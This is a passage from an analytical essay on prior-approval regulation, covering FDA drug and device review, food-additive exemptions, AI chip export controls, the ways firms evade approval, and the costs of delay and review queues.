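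A very strict standard can also discourage useful research. *Research and the Approval Process* (Henry and Ottaviani, 2019) presents a model in which the company and the regulator start with the same information and the company pays for all the tests. A regulator that decides case by case tends to ask for too much evidence because it doesn't bear the cost. Companies expect this and give up early on products that more testing might have shown to be worth approving. Both sides do better if the regulator commits in advance to a more lenient standard.

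If testing is expensive enough and delay harmful enough, society can do better by letting companies decide when to sell and leaving doctors and patients to judge the evidence. That is a serious argument against prior approval, but it assumes that companies cannot hide their results. Henry and Ottaviani also find that a regulator that takes the cost of research into account should sometimes commit to a stricter standard, to discourage companies from testing unpromising drugs.

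### One main trial as the default

The FDA has made its test easier to pass. In February 2026 its commissioner, Marty Makary, and Vinay Prasad, who headed its centre for biological products, announced that one main trial plus confirmatory evidence would be the default basis for approving new drugs. Confirmatory evidence can include laboratory work on how the drug acts, animal studies, results from similar drugs and the records of ordinary patients. Gibson Dunn's *One and Done* points out that the law already allowed this, so the FDA changed only its policy.

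Prasad and Makary (2026), in *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval*, accept that a second trial reduces an inert drug's chance of passing from 250 in 10,000 to 6 in 10,000. But they argue that this mattered more when companies tested substances without knowing how they worked. Researchers can now often identify a drug's mechanism and measure its intermediate effects in the body, so a second trial is only one of several ways to show that it works. A main trial costs between $30 million and $150 million and may take years. They add that two badly designed trials can mislead as easily as one, and that reviewers will be able to examine a single trial more closely. The FDA may still require two trials when the drug's mechanism is unclear, or when the first trial measured only a short-term or indirect outcome or had some other weakness.

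Much of the criticism was about process. In Al-Faruque (2026), *Experts react to FDA's shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs*, the former FDA official Peter Pitts asked whom the agency had consulted and why it had published a two-page opinion piece without draft guidance. The former commissioner Robert Califf considered the scientific factors reasonable but wanted more detail. Richard Pazdur, who had briefly run the FDA's drug centre, said the change was one of his reasons for leaving. Makary told STAT, in *FDA to lower number of trials required for approval of drugs*, that the change would take effect once the agency updated its guidance.

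The new default formalizes an existing trend. Kaplan (2026), in *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals*, found that one had been the most common number of studies supporting a new drug's approval since 2017. Cancer drugs and drugs for rare diseases often needed only one main trial before the announcement. The change is therefore more likely to affect drugs for common diseases, according to AJMC, a medical news publisher. Those drugs can have very large markets, and applicants gain the most from bluffing when the market is large.

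If the single trial only has to pass at 2.5%, the break-even value falls from $80 billion to $2 billion. With Prasad and Makary's range of trial costs, it would be between $1.2 billion and $6 billion. A successful drug for a common disease can easily be worth more than that.

Confirmatory evidence could make up the difference. Let *g* be the probability that a worthless drug can supply acceptable confirmatory evidence, and suppose this is independent of the trial's result. The false-pass rate is then 0.025*g*. To deter a bluff with the $10 billion drug, *g* has to be below 20%, and to do as well as a second trial, it has to be 2.5% or less. An inert powder would probably fail either standard. A drug that acts on its biological target as intended but does nothing for the patient is a more realistic danger, because the evidence about its mechanism would be good.

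The FDA could also demand a stronger result from the single trial. Makary told STAT that one well-designed trial can have the same statistical power as two, and it can in fact have more. If two separate trials would each pass 80% of useful drugs, 64% would pass both. A single trial with as many patients as the two combined, and a threshold of 0.0625%, would pass about 77% of useful drugs and no more worthless ones. But a trial that large would save much less money, and Prasad and Makary do not set a stricter threshold.

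Reviewers have often required stronger evidence from a single trial than a 2.5% false-pass rate. Bates and colleagues cite a review of drugs approved on one main trial between 2012 and 2016, excluding those for cancer and rare diseases. All of them had results that a worthless drug would match less than once in 400 trials, assuming the review used the usual two-sided measure. With a false-pass rate of one in 400 and trials at $50 million each, a company testing a worthless drug would break even only if approval were worth $20 billion. If reviewers continue to expect results that strong, the new default will tempt few companies to test drugs they believe are worthless.

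Prasad and Makary's point about bad design also applies to the two-trial rule, whose false-pass rate is 0.0625% only if the trials are independent. A shared flaw can undermine both trials, just as it can disable a reactor's backup cooling systems. Suppose both trials compare the drug with the same outdated treatment, so that a worthless drug that passes the first has a 20% chance of passing the second. The combined false-pass rate is then 0.5%, eight times the rate for independent trials.

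The change seems better justified if the approving body only has to balance the two errors. The lowest of Montazerhodjat and Lo's 25 thresholds was 1.1%, so by their estimate, requiring two trials was too strict for every disease on their list. Whether that holds depends on which drugs companies now bring to trial. Prasad and Makary expect a "surge in drug development". If the share of drugs that succeed in Phase 3 then falls well below 58% despite the easier test, companies are probably testing more drugs that are unlikely to work.

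## Ways around an approval requirement

In these models, all companies submit their products for testing. In practice, many try to avoid the test or make it measure the wrong thing. They can stay outside the requirement's scope, use a less demanding approval route, get approval for one use and switch to another, cheat on the test, split or combine activities, or act without approval.

### Staying outside the boundary

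An American company that sells a capsule to treat heart disease needs the FDA's approval, because the capsule counts as a drug. If the company says only that the capsule "supports heart health", it can usually sell it as a dietary supplement. Under a 1994 law, the FDA must show that a supplement is unsafe before removing it from sale. Supplement ingredients also fall outside the legal definition of a food additive, according to Gibson Dunn's *FDA Proposes Mandatory GRAS Notification for Food Substances* (2026), so they avoid the approval rules for additives as well as those for drugs. In 2019 the FDA's commissioner estimated that the market had grown from about 4,000 products to at least 50,000 since the 1994 law.

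In 1997, after reports of heart attacks and strokes, the FDA proposed limits on the herbal supplement ephedra, a stimulant. It did not ban ephedra until 2004, after a 23-year-old baseball player who had taken it died. Companies must notify the FDA before they sell an ingredient that is new since 1994, and a 2006 law requires them to report serious reactions. Both requirements help the agency build a case against a supplement, but the agency still has to prove that case.

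Exporters need a licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, to sell AI chips above certain numerical thresholds to China, but a company can avoid this requirement by redesigning its chips. The 2022 thresholds covered chips that combined high computing speed with fast links to other chips. Nvidia cut the link speed of its A100 chip from 600 to 400 gigabytes a second, left the computing speed alone, and sold the result in China as the A800.

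BIS closed that gap in 2023, partly by measuring a chip's total processing performance and its performance density, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025). Nvidia then designed the H20, which calculates at about a seventh of the speed of its H100 but has faster memory, which matters a great deal for running a finished AI model. In 2025 the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence for the H20. Naming one product is quicker than rewriting the rule and doesn't give designers a new threshold to stay under, but it works only if officials notice the product in time.

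The argument has since moved from which chips need a license to whether the government should grant one. The government agreed to H20 sales in August 2025. In January 2026, according to the law firm Pillsbury, BIS stopped presuming that it would deny license applications for certain advanced chips and began to review them case by case.

Instead of importing chips, Chinese companies that could not legally buy an advanced Nvidia processor could also rent time on one abroad, according to TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware*. BIS did not restrict this until November 2026.

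### Taking a lighter route

A company that needs approval may still be able to choose an easier form of review. Many American medical devices qualify for easier review because they are substantially equivalent to a device already on sale. Small differences can add up over a series of these comparisons, even if each comparison is reasonable. If each new model is allowed to fail 5% more often than the one before it, the twentieth new model could fail about 2.7 times as often as the original, although no reviewer saw a difference of more than 5%.

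In 2005 the FDA cleared a metal-on-metal artificial hip, the DePuy ASR XL, as substantially equivalent to older implants, without requiring a clinical trial. DePuy recalled its ASR hips in 2010, after about 93,000 patients worldwide had received one. The company reported that about 13% of ASR XL patients had needed another operation within five years. In 2013 Brent Ardaugh and colleagues traced the ASR XL's chain of equivalence claims through 95 devices and more than five decades. In 2016 the FDA closed the equivalence route for this type of hip by requiring full approval.

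Food companies can avoid approval even more easily, through the exemption for additives that experts generally recognize as safe. Perrone (2026) reports in *FDA’s new additive list isn’t a ban — and won’t be checked* that the exemption dates from the late 1950s and was meant for common ingredients such as spices and vinegar. The FDA policed it for years, but this took time and money, and in 1997 the agency began letting companies decide for themselves whether a new additive qualified. Food companies maintain that their internal reviews are as rigorous as the FDA's.

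In 2022 Daily Harvest sold a lentil dish containing tara flour, a new ingredient, and about 400 people reported falling ill. CHLPI, a health law centre at Harvard, says that more than 130 went to hospital and that investigators found the flour to be the most likely cause. The FDA says it has found no evidence that the flour caused the outbreak. The agency examined the flour's legal status only because people had become ill, and in May 2024 it concluded that the flour was not generally recognized as safe and so had needed approval all along.

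The effort to end self-declaration has narrowed. In March 2025 the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., told the FDA to explore eliminating it, according to the National Law Review. The rule the agency proposed in August 2026 would only require companies to notify it of their safety conclusions. The acting commissioner, Kyle Diamantas, told reporters that compulsory reviews would need an act of Congress. Susan Mayne, a former head of the FDA's food programme, told Perrone that the agency would still not review most of the ingredients that companies declare safe.

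Even the duty to notify would be weak. Gibson Dunn points out that a company could start selling an ingredient before notifying the FDA. If it never did, the FDA would consider that when choosing which ingredients already on sale to review. Ingredients already in use could qualify for a shorter submission without the underlying safety data. These provisions largely support the complaint by the consumer group CSPI (2026) that the proposal lacks clear enforcement and leaves a gap for thousands of existing chemicals.

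The proposal would make more difference by changing what happens when a company asks the FDA to stop evaluating its notice. At present, a company that expects an unfavourable answer can do this with no regulatory consequences, and 231 of the 1,215 notices resolved so far ended this way. Under the proposal, a company that stopped the evaluation would not have met its duty to notify.

None of this is in force. The FDA is accepting comments until 9 December 2026, and companies would have about 20 months to comply after it published a final rule. New York's legislature passed a bill that would have made companies disclose their safety data, but Governor Kathy Hochul vetoed it because she wanted to leave reform to the FDA (Zimmerman, *New York governor vetoes GRAS disclosure bill*, November 2026).

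### Approval for one use, then another

Because doctors may prescribe an approved drug for any purpose, a company can seek approval for the use that is easiest to prove and earn most of the drug's revenue from other uses. The FDA approved Neurontin in 1993 as an additional treatment for epilepsy. Its maker, Warner-Lambert, then illegally promoted it for unapproved uses such as treating bipolar disorder and pain. The company pleaded guilty in 2004, in a settlement that cost $430 million. Neurontin had brought in about $2.7 billion in 2003.

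Congress could forbid off-label prescribing, but this would also stop useful treatments, including many for children and for rare cancers, where companies seldom pay for the trials needed to add a use to the label. Still, David Radley and colleagues estimated in 2006 that about a fifth of prescriptions for common drugs were off-label and that nearly three-quarters of those had little or no scientific support.

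Exporting countries face the same problem with technology that has both civil and military uses. In the 1950s Canada agreed to supply India with a research reactor, and the United States supplied heavy water for it, on the condition that India use them for peaceful purposes. India made plutonium in the reactor and used it in a nuclear explosion in 1974. It called the explosion peaceful, which allowed it to claim that it had met the condition. Supplier countries responded by forming a group to coordinate their export conditions, and the United States later required most buyers to accept inspection of all their nuclear facilities.

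The Chinese chip trade raised a similar issue, because a promise about use is hard to check once the goods have left. According to the Congressional Research Service, BIS waived licences until 2020 for some exports to Chinese military firms if the items were for non-military uses. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the remote access controls BIS introduced in November 2026 also apply when someone changes the use of a chip after export, even if that person had no part in the original sale. Officials still have to find out that the use has changed.

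### Deceiving the test

American law bars a carmaker from selling a new model without an emissions certificate from the EPA. From 2009 to 2015, Volkswagen obtained certificates for diesel cars that broke the limits in normal driving. In a laboratory test, the car stands on rollers and follows a fixed pattern of speeds while nobody turns the steering wheel. Volkswagen's software detected these conditions and switched the pollution controls fully on. On the road it turned them down, and the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

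A stricter limit would not have helped, because Volkswagen's software raised the cars' chance of passing to nearly 100%. A second test of the same type would not have helped either, because its result would not have been independent of the first. Researchers at West Virginia University uncovered the problem by fitting portable equipment to cars and driving them on ordinary roads. Volkswagen blamed technical faults for more than a year. It confessed in September 2015, after regulators made clear that they would not certify its 2016 diesels without an explanation. Prior approval had failed to prevent the fraud, but it helped expose it because the company needed new certificates every year.

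The EPA then told carmakers that it would add tests under conditions that drivers might normally encounter, without saying in advance what the tests would be. Unpredictable tests make deception harder, but they are also harder for honest companies to prepare for. They work best when a product cannot detect that it is being tested, which is hard to ensure if its software can examine its surroundings.

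### Dividing one activity into many

If small activities need less approval than large ones, an applicant may describe one large activity as many small ones. The US Army Corps of Engineers had a general permit for utility lines that limited the loss of wetland to half an acre per project, but the Corps counted each separate water crossing as a project. In 2012 it let the 485-mile Gulf Coast oil pipeline go ahead under this permit with more than 2,000 crossings. In principle, 2,000 crossings could together destroy 1,000 acres of wetland without exceeding the limit. The Corps also had to judge that the cumulative damage would be minimal, and a federal appeals court upheld its decision in 2015.

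The usual remedy is to add the parts together, as BIS does in its new controls on renting chips. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that provides companies based in China and certain other countries with more than 12 million units of total processing performance, or roughly 760 H100 chips. To stop operators from spreading the chips over several sites, BIS adds together data centres that are networked to work as one.

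An operator can stay under the threshold by keeping its sites unconnected. This is a serious limitation for customers training a large AI model, which normally takes thousands of closely connected chips, but it matters much less to customers running many copies of a finished model. On the day the controls took effect, Morrison Foerster advised operators to assess whether BIS would count their sites together and whether to separate the computing power that serves Chinese customers.

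### Combining acts that are harmless alone

Adding the parts together works when each part does a little of the same harm, but not when the parts are harmless on their own and dangerous together. For example, the FDA approved the allergy drug terfenadine in 1985. Most patients could take it safely because the liver broke it down quickly. Ketoconazole, an antifungal already on sale, blocks the enzyme that does this. In patients who took both, terfenadine could build up and disturb the heart's rhythm, and some died. The FDA required a prominent warning in 1992, and the drug left the American market in 1998.

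Let *h* be the harm done by an act or a combination of acts. The problem arises when

*h*(*a*) = 0 and *h*(*b*) = 0, but *h*(*a*, *b*) > 0.

Suppose an approving body considers *a* and *b* separately. It would see the same facts whether or not the two are dangerous together, so it must either approve both or refuse something that is harmless alone. More careful reviewers would not solve this, because they would still examine each one separately. The order of applications makes the problem worse, since *b* may not exist yet when the body considers *a*, and people may depend on *a* by the time *b* arrives.

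Checking every combination soon becomes impossible. The 2,000 approved acts in the earlier invented example form 1,999,000 pairs and about 1.3 billion groups of three. Drug regulators manage part of the problem by looking for shared mechanisms. Developers now test whether a new drug affects the main enzymes that break down other drugs, so a few experiments can cover thousands of pairs. A company that puts two drugs in one pill also needs approval for the combination, although a doctor can prescribe the same two drugs as separate pills.

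These methods are designed for accidental combinations. Someone who wants to cause harm can look for combinations that no standard test covers, and can divide the steps among several people or apply to several agencies, none of which sees the whole plan. An approving body would learn more if it licensed the person instead of the act and required disclosure of everything that person does. But this would intrude much more on privacy and freedom, and the body still could not detect a plan shared among applicants who seem unconnected.

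### Acting without approval

Some people ignore the requirement altogether, as the dealers who took over Britain's trade in new drugs did. Whether this pays depends on enforcement. If breaking the rule earns *G*, the authorities catch the offender with probability *q*, and the penalty costs *F*, a purely financial calculation favours obedience only when

*qF* > *G*.

To deter a smuggler who makes $10 million on a shipment and has a 5% chance of being caught, the penalty would have to be more than $200 million. A shell company set up for one shipment cannot pay that, so fines alone will not deter its owners. The threat of prison may, if investigators can identify them.

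AI chip smuggling appears to be substantial. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) reports an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that more than 1.5 gigawatts' worth of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China. At one to two kilowatts per chip, including cooling and other equipment, that would be around a million chips. The estimate is second-hand and hard to check, but even a fraction of that number would be a serious enforcement failure.

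According to the same firm, companies have delayed or cancelled $12.58 billion of AI cloud business since BIS restricted remote access. If that is right, the restriction has had a large effect on companies that operate openly and have a reputation and other business to protect. It will have less effect on people who already conceal what they do. An activity is also easier to detect when it needs bulky goods or many customers than when a company can do it privately, such as by running its own AI model on its own computers.

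### Wide boundaries and exemptions

A legislature can make an approval requirement harder to avoid by defining the covered activities broadly, but the requirement will then also cover many harmless activities. The people affected will ask for exemptions, often with good reason. Each exemption describes activities that need no approval, so people can look for ways to make their own activity fit that description, just as they would search a list of prohibitions for gaps.

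American food law requires approval for anything intentionally added to food, but it exempts familiar ingredients such as vinegar, for which requiring approval would be absurd. Companies then used the exemption for thousands of newer substances. A 2026 proposal would require companies to notify the FDA when they use the exemption, but it has seven exceptions.

Chip controls developed differently because the broad rule was dropped before it was enforced. Issued by the Biden administration in January 2025, it would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide, except in the United States and 18 partner countries, and restricted Chinese access to computing power abroad. After protests from industry and allies, the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, which left the rental gap open for another 18 months. The November 2026 controls are narrower.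 They restrict remote access and add licence requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, where BIS sees a risk of diversion to China, but they exempt qualifying American-owned buyers. Smugglers can still try to obtain chips through other countries or through buyers with an American parent company.

Exemptions can therefore reduce the advantage that prior approval has over an ordinary ban. In the invented example, that advantage disappeared once 5,000 acts had become legal at the same error rate. Exempt acts count towards that total, and no reviewer has looked at them individually. A general permit is often better because it leaves the agency some control.

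### Why the boundary must be testable beforehand

A rule could try to avoid this trade-off by defining the forbidden activity by the harm it causes. For example, some proposals to ban artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities, cover any AI that could lead to human extinction. In *The Problem with Defining an "AGI Ban" by Outcome*, a lawyer objects that such a ban would apply only after the harm had happened, when nobody would be left to enforce it.

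A law can forbid creating a risk before anyone is hurt, but developers and officials would need a way to recognize the risk in advance. If they disagreed about whether a system posed that risk, the definition would not settle the matter. The lawyer recommends defining the ban by measurable precursors, as arms control does. Nuclear inspectors work with quantities such as 8 kilograms of plutonium, and missile controls apply to systems that can carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres. Officials can check these before anyone launches anything.

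Approval can still depend on outcomes. The FDA decides whether a drug is safe, but a company only needs to know whether it is selling a new drug to know whether it must apply. The rule for who must apply should therefore depend on facts available at the start, leaving the harder question of harm for the review, when the applicant has to produce evidence.

Companies can design around any boundary precise enough to test, as Nvidia did with the A800. The lawyer expects policymakers to choose computing power as the boundary if nobody offers them anything better, and companies to optimize against it. Tests of what a model can do, such as copying itself or deceiving people, would track the danger more closely, but nobody can run them on a model that does not exist yet, so they cannot determine who needs permission to start building one. A reader who replied to the article proposed limiting the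 computation used in training, among other limits, and conceded that better algorithms might eventually make a desktop computer sufficient. Any such limit would need regular revision, and the government would need a power like the one it used on the H20 to cover products that fall just below the line.

### What a tireless searcher would find

AI that searches for loopholes would help most with gaps visible in published text, such as scope boundaries, exemptions, lighter approval routes, and thresholds that people can stay under by splitting an activity into smaller parts. It can try thousands of readings privately, with little effort, before its user does anything a regulator could notice. The model that Liu and colleagues trained did well at similar work.

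Such a searcher may improve most on people when it looks for combinations, because no human team can consider 1.3 billion groups of three. To find the harmful ones, it would have to know how the acts interact as well as what the law says, so progress would depend on how well AI can predict physical and economic effects. The regulator could run the same search, but it would have to find nearly all the dangerous combinations to stop an attacker who needs only one.

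Search helps less with switching from an approved use to another, because it is already widely known that doctors can prescribe drugs off-label and that a civil reactor can make plutonium. To deceive a test, a searcher can study published procedures for signs that distinguish the test from ordinary use, but cannot rehearse for conditions that the regulator keeps secret and changes each time.

AI would help least with acting without approval, because no interpretation of the rules makes that legal. It could plan a smuggling route or draft the papers for a shell company, but someone would still have to obtain the chips, move them past customs and find a building with enough electricity to run them.

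## Delay, lost innovation and queues

People who evade an approval requirement also avoid its burdens. Researchers can directly measure how long those who comply wait, but what companies would have developed under different rules is harder to estimate. Most disputes about the burden of prior approval are about that estimate.

### New medicines after 1962

An average of 42 new chemical entities, drugs with an active ingredient that nobody has sold before, reached the American market each year between 1951 and 1962. Between 1963 and 1970 the average was 16. In a 1973 study, Peltzman attributed the entire fall to the 1962 amendments. He used data from before the amendments to fit a model that predicts the number of new drugs from measures of demand, such as prescriptions and spending on doctors. He then estimated how many drugs companies would have introduced afterwards without the amendments,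 and counted the whole shortfall as the effect of the law.

The shortfall would matter little if the missing drugs were worthless. Peltzman looked at assessments by hospitals, the American Medical Association and experts who advised state welfare agencies. These suggested that, both before and after 1962, fewer than 10% of new drugs were ineffective. The FDA's own review of older products found about 30% of them ineffective, but many of those products were copies or combinations of existing drugs, and the review counted a product as ineffective if nobody had good evidence that it worked. According to the Becker Friedman Institute, a research centre at the University of Chicago, Peltzman estimated that the net cost to consumers was about the same as a 5–10% tax on all prescriptions.

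The FDA first replied that the number of important new drugs had not fallen. It later accepted that it had, but said that chemists were running out of discoveries to make. The economist Stanley Lebergott told Congress that thalidomide had made doctors and companies so cautious that fewer adventurous drugs would have appeared even "if the entire FDA staff had gone fishing". Others pointed out that safety tests had become more thorough and expensive, and that companies would have adopted them anyway to protect themselves from lawsuits. Peltzman could not separate these other possible causes from the effect of the law, because he attributed to the law the part of the fall that demand did not explain.

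*Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation* (Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas, 1978) used Britain as a comparison. A shortage of discoveries should have affected Britain too, because British companies worked with the same science. So should greater caution, because thalidomide had harmed British families directly. But Britain introduced only a safety review in 1963 and did not require formal proof of effectiveness until 1971. The table shows how many new drugs each country's industry discovered and introduced at home per $1 million of inflation-adjusted research spending.

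| | United States | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| 1960–61 | 0.232 | 0.408 |
| 1962–66 | 0.054 | 0.232 |
| 1966–70 | 0.039 | 0.144 |
| 1970–74 | 0.029 | 0.061 |

Between 1960–61 and 1966–70, the productivity of drug research fell about sixfold in the United States and about threefold in Britain. If American productivity would otherwise have fallen only as much as Britain's, the American rules roughly doubled the cost of developing a new drug. In a more detailed analysis, Grabowski and colleagues estimated that the rules raised the cost by a factor of 1.8 to 2.3, which was more than a third of the total rise in costs. For one of these estimates, they measured the strictness of regulation by the FDA's approval time, which rose from seven months in 1962 to 27 months after 1967.

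Peltzman therefore seems to have been right that the law reduced innovation substantially, but wrong to blame it for the whole decline. The British comparison is limited because it includes only two years before the change. It may also understate the law's effect, because British companies developed drugs with the American market in mind, so American rules probably raised their costs too. Britain's later experience supports the regulatory explanation. After Britain began to require proof of effectiveness in 1971, productivity there fell by more than half, compared with about a quarter in the United States.

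These figures leave out what patients lose while they wait for a drug that is eventually approved. Casey Mulligan's *Peltzman Revisited* estimates that a half-year delay in the COVID-19 vaccines cost about $1 trillion in the United States alone, even though approval was much faster than usual. Part of this cost came from people turning to potentially harmful remedies outside the FDA's control. A pandemic is an extreme case, since few drugs are so valuable to so many people at once. The estimate also depends on how many people would have accepted a vaccine with less evidence behind it.

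Faster approval can discourage innovation. Mulligan found that when the FDA made it easier to sell generic drugs, inventors had less reason to develop new drugs because they expected more competition. Consumers still benefited overall because prices fell.

### Medical devices under heavier and lighter review

The FDA divides medical devices into thousands of narrow types. *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (Stern, 2017) found that the first company to seek approval for a new type of high-risk device waited 7.2 months, or 34%, longer than the companies that followed. This implies a wait of about 28 months for the first company and 21 for the others. Stern estimated that a delay of this length adds at least 7% to the cost of bringing a new high-risk device to market. Earlier studies of drugs had found that the first company had an advantage.

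Stern found that approval times for medical devices had little to do with how new the technology was. According to FDAnews' *Regulatory Uncertainty Slows Approvals of Novel Devices*, a new product category brought a longer wait even for technology as familiar as the implantable defibrillator. Waits became noticeably shorter once the FDA published objective guidelines. This suggests that much of the delay came from uncertainty about what evidence the agency wanted, which it could reduce without lowering its standards. Until it does, the first applicant pays to find out what evidence is needed, and its competitors benefit. Small firms, which can least afford this, were less likely to go first.

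Rogers (2025), in *Regulating the Innovators*, studied what happened when the FDA moved entire types of medical device to lighter review. Twelve types, including daily-wear soft contact lenses, went from full approval to the substantial-equivalence route. In a survey of mostly young companies, full approval cost $75 million on average and the substantial-equivalence route $24 million. The FDA also moved dozens of simpler types, such as ventilator tubing, from the substantial-equivalence route to a class where companies generally only register their facilities. Rogers compared each reclassified type with others that had similar records before the change, and checked the results against types that treat similar conditions or that the FDA moved later.

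| Change after the move | Full approval to substantial equivalence | Substantial equivalence to registration |
|---|---|---|
| Patents filed | Up 140% or more | Up 62%, but uncertain |
| New firms entering | Up 600% | Up 72% |
| Prices of related procedures | No clear change | Down 32% |
| Serious harm to patients | No clear change, but possibly more hospitalizations | Hospitalizations down 61–71% |

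The 600% increase starts from a low base of one new firm per device type every ten years, so it would mean about seven firms in the same period. The estimated fall in prices depends on which medical procedures are matched with which devices. Rogers used a language model for the matching, and when human coders did it instead, the estimated fall was 14%.

Surprisingly, hospitalizations fell when devices no longer needed clearance. Rogers attributes this to liability. In the 1990s, FDA clearance often protected a manufacturer from lawsuits, and companies lost this protection when their devices stopped needing clearance. Safety improved most at large companies, which fits Shavell's point that liability has little effect on a company that could not pay damages. In 2015 the FDA deregulated more devices, whose manufacturers already lacked the legal protection, and safety did not improve. On this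 evidence, the devices became safer because liability was stronger, not because the review was removed. A legislature might have got the same benefit by keeping the review and abolishing the legal protection.

Device types that had been in use for longer did better after the change. Rogers estimates that moving a type from full approval to substantial equivalence makes it less safe only if the type is less than about 30 years old. For the move to registration alone, the threshold is 63 years. More than 80% of the types that still need full approval are over 30 years old, though these thresholds are rough, since the 30-year one is based on a small number of device types. The results do not show that lighter review would be safe for new inventions, because the FDA chose established types that it already considered less risky.

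### Why reactors became more expensive

Van Doren's *Nuclear Power* counts 107 American nuclear plants built from 1967 to 1978 and reports that plant costs more than doubled with each doubling of total capacity. In most industries, costs fall as companies gain experience. Critics of nuclear regulation often blame it for the difference.

*Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020) examined five decades of data on construction costs. Even when a company reused an existing design, the later plants cost more than the first. Indirect costs, such as head-office engineering and on-site supervision, made up 72% of the increase between 1976 and 1987. Builders also became slower at putting steel and concrete in place. The cost of a containment building more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and safety rules explain only part of that. MIT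 News's account of the study also attributes some of the excess cost to changes in safety rules.

Regulation's share of the increase is hard to express as a single percentage. If an inspection holds up a crew, the lost hours look like low productivity, and if a rule changes during construction, the redesign looks like extra engineering at head office. Counting only the costs that clearly come from safety rules therefore probably understates the rules' effect. But the study also provides evidence that regulation does not explain the whole increase, because it found that construction was poorly adapted to site conditions, which would have caused problems under any rules.

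Most of these costs also come from what the rules require of a plant, not from the wait for a licence. A company that has to build a thicker wall pays for it however quickly the NRC approves the drawings. Delay costs far more after construction has started than before. If a developer has already spent $5 billion, financed at 7% interest, another year of waiting costs $350 million. Reviewing the design before construction can therefore save money even if the review takes longer.

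### Permission or experiment

Some people conclude from this record that governments should seldom require approval in advance, a position they call permissionless innovation. The policy analyst Adam Thierer defines it in *The Proper Governance Default for AI* (Technology Liberation Front, 2022) as the idea that the law should generally permit experiments with new technologies and business models unless they are shown to be harmful. He argues that people improve a product by trying it, seeing it fail and correcting it, so a rule that forbids trials until the inventor proves there is no danger also prevents the learning that would make the product safer and cheaper. He quotes J. Storrs Hall's claim that "regulation clobbered the learning curve" in nuclear power, nanotechnology and advanced aviation.

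Thierer adds that rules made in advance can guard against imaginary dangers and miss real ones, because some problems appear only in use. Rules also go out of date. He cites a 2017 survey that found 68% of American federal regulations had never been updated. He would rely mainly on lawsuits, product recalls, consumer protection law and voluntary standards, which respond to harm after it occurs or adapt as people learn.

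Thierer does not apply this default when the potential harm is highly probable, immediate, irreversible, catastrophic or directly threatening to life. In those cases he accepts the strictest controls, and he gives autonomous weapons as an example. Any one of these conditions seems to be enough, so the exception could be very wide and might cover, for example, most new heart drugs. Supporters and opponents of prior approval may therefore disagree less about the principle than about which products are dangerous enough to need it and how easily society could correct a mistake.

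The main reply is that people do not necessarily learn much from using a product. AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) cites the law professor Amy Kapczynski, who argues that people knew little about how drugs worked until an agency gave companies a reason to find out. A company that cannot sell a drug without evidence will pay for trials. The FDA then makes much of that evidence public, so doctors, insurers and researchers can use it. The institute also argues that requiring approval gives companies a much stronger reason to comply than fines do, since a rich technology company can treat a fine as a routine expense.

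An approval requirement can create a market for good products as well as delay them, because it can give buyers a reason to trust them. Suppose half of all new drugs work, and a dose is worth $100 to a patient if it works and nothing if it doesn't. Patients who can't tell which drugs work will pay at most $50 on average. A company whose drug works but costs $60 a dose to make won't sell it unless patients trust a test that identifies the good drugs. The AI Now Institute concedes that the FDA's requirements also hinder competition, and it doesn't take a position on whether AI needs its own agency.

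Grennan and Town (2015), in *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality*, compared the American and European markets for coronary stents, the mesh tubes that hold arteries open, from 2004 to 2013. The United States required proof that a stent was effective, while Europe required only evidence of safety. European doctors could choose from 39 stents on average, compared with 11 in the United States, and stents sold in both markets reached Europe ten months earlier. But companies had published a clinical trial for just 20% of the stents sold only in Europe, compared with 85% of those approved in the United States.

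Grennan and Town also looked at how European doctors used a stent during its American trial. As the trial progressed, use of the stent became less volatile and increased on average, which suggests that doctors were learning from the results. Neither change occurred with stents that were not in American trials. Grennan and Town found almost no sign that European hospitals learned about stents by using them, probably because nobody systematically linked each stent to the patient's outcome. This is a problem for Thierer's argument, which depends on people learning from experience.

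In Grennan and Town's model, the American testing requirement for stents was about as good as any alternative. Europe could have increased the total benefit to patients, hospitals and manufacturers by 5–8% by requiring at least six more months of trials. However, the model covers only stents that companies had already developed, so it leaves out inventions that they abandoned because approval would cost too much. The results also show that permissionless innovation would need good monitoring after sale. If doctors learned as much from that monitoring as from trials, at no extra cost, stents could go on sale earlier and the total benefit would rise by 19%.

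Together with Rogers's results, this supports strict review for new types of product and lighter review once people understand how those products fail. But it is difficult to get an agency to relax its requirements. The FDA, for example, took nearly ten years to move soft contact lenses to a less strictly regulated class.

### Why waiting times can suddenly grow

Approval takes longer when applications have to wait their turn. Let *μ* be the number of reviews an agency can complete in a year and *λ* the number of applications it receives. If applications arrive at random and some take longer to review than others, the simplest model of a queue gives the average time from application to decision, in years, as

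*T* = 1/(*μ* − *λ*).

The table shows the results for an agency that can complete 100 reviews a year.

| Applications a year | Average time to a decision | Average number of undecided applications |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 18 days | 4 |
| 95 | 73 days | 19 |
| 99 | 1 year | 99 |
| More than 100 | Grows without limit | Grows without limit |

When applications increase from 80 to 99, or about 24%, the average wait becomes 20 times as long. This is because reviewers cannot save spare time from quiet months, and an agency with almost no spare capacity takes very long to catch up after a busy one. An agency can therefore have enough staff for the average workload and still be very slow.

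Adding a little capacity shortens the wait just as sharply. With 99 applications a year, raising capacity from 100 reviews to 105 would cut the average wait from a year to 61 days. If the agency receives 120 applications a year and can complete only 100, the backlog grows by 20 a year. After five years, a new applicant would have 100 others ahead of it and wait about a year for its turn.

Real agencies review many applications at once, and a complicated review takes months even when nobody else is waiting. The formula is therefore better at showing how waits change than at predicting how long they will be. It also assumes that people keep applying however long the queue gets, but in practice some give up, which shortens the queue.

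### What deadlines did at the FDA

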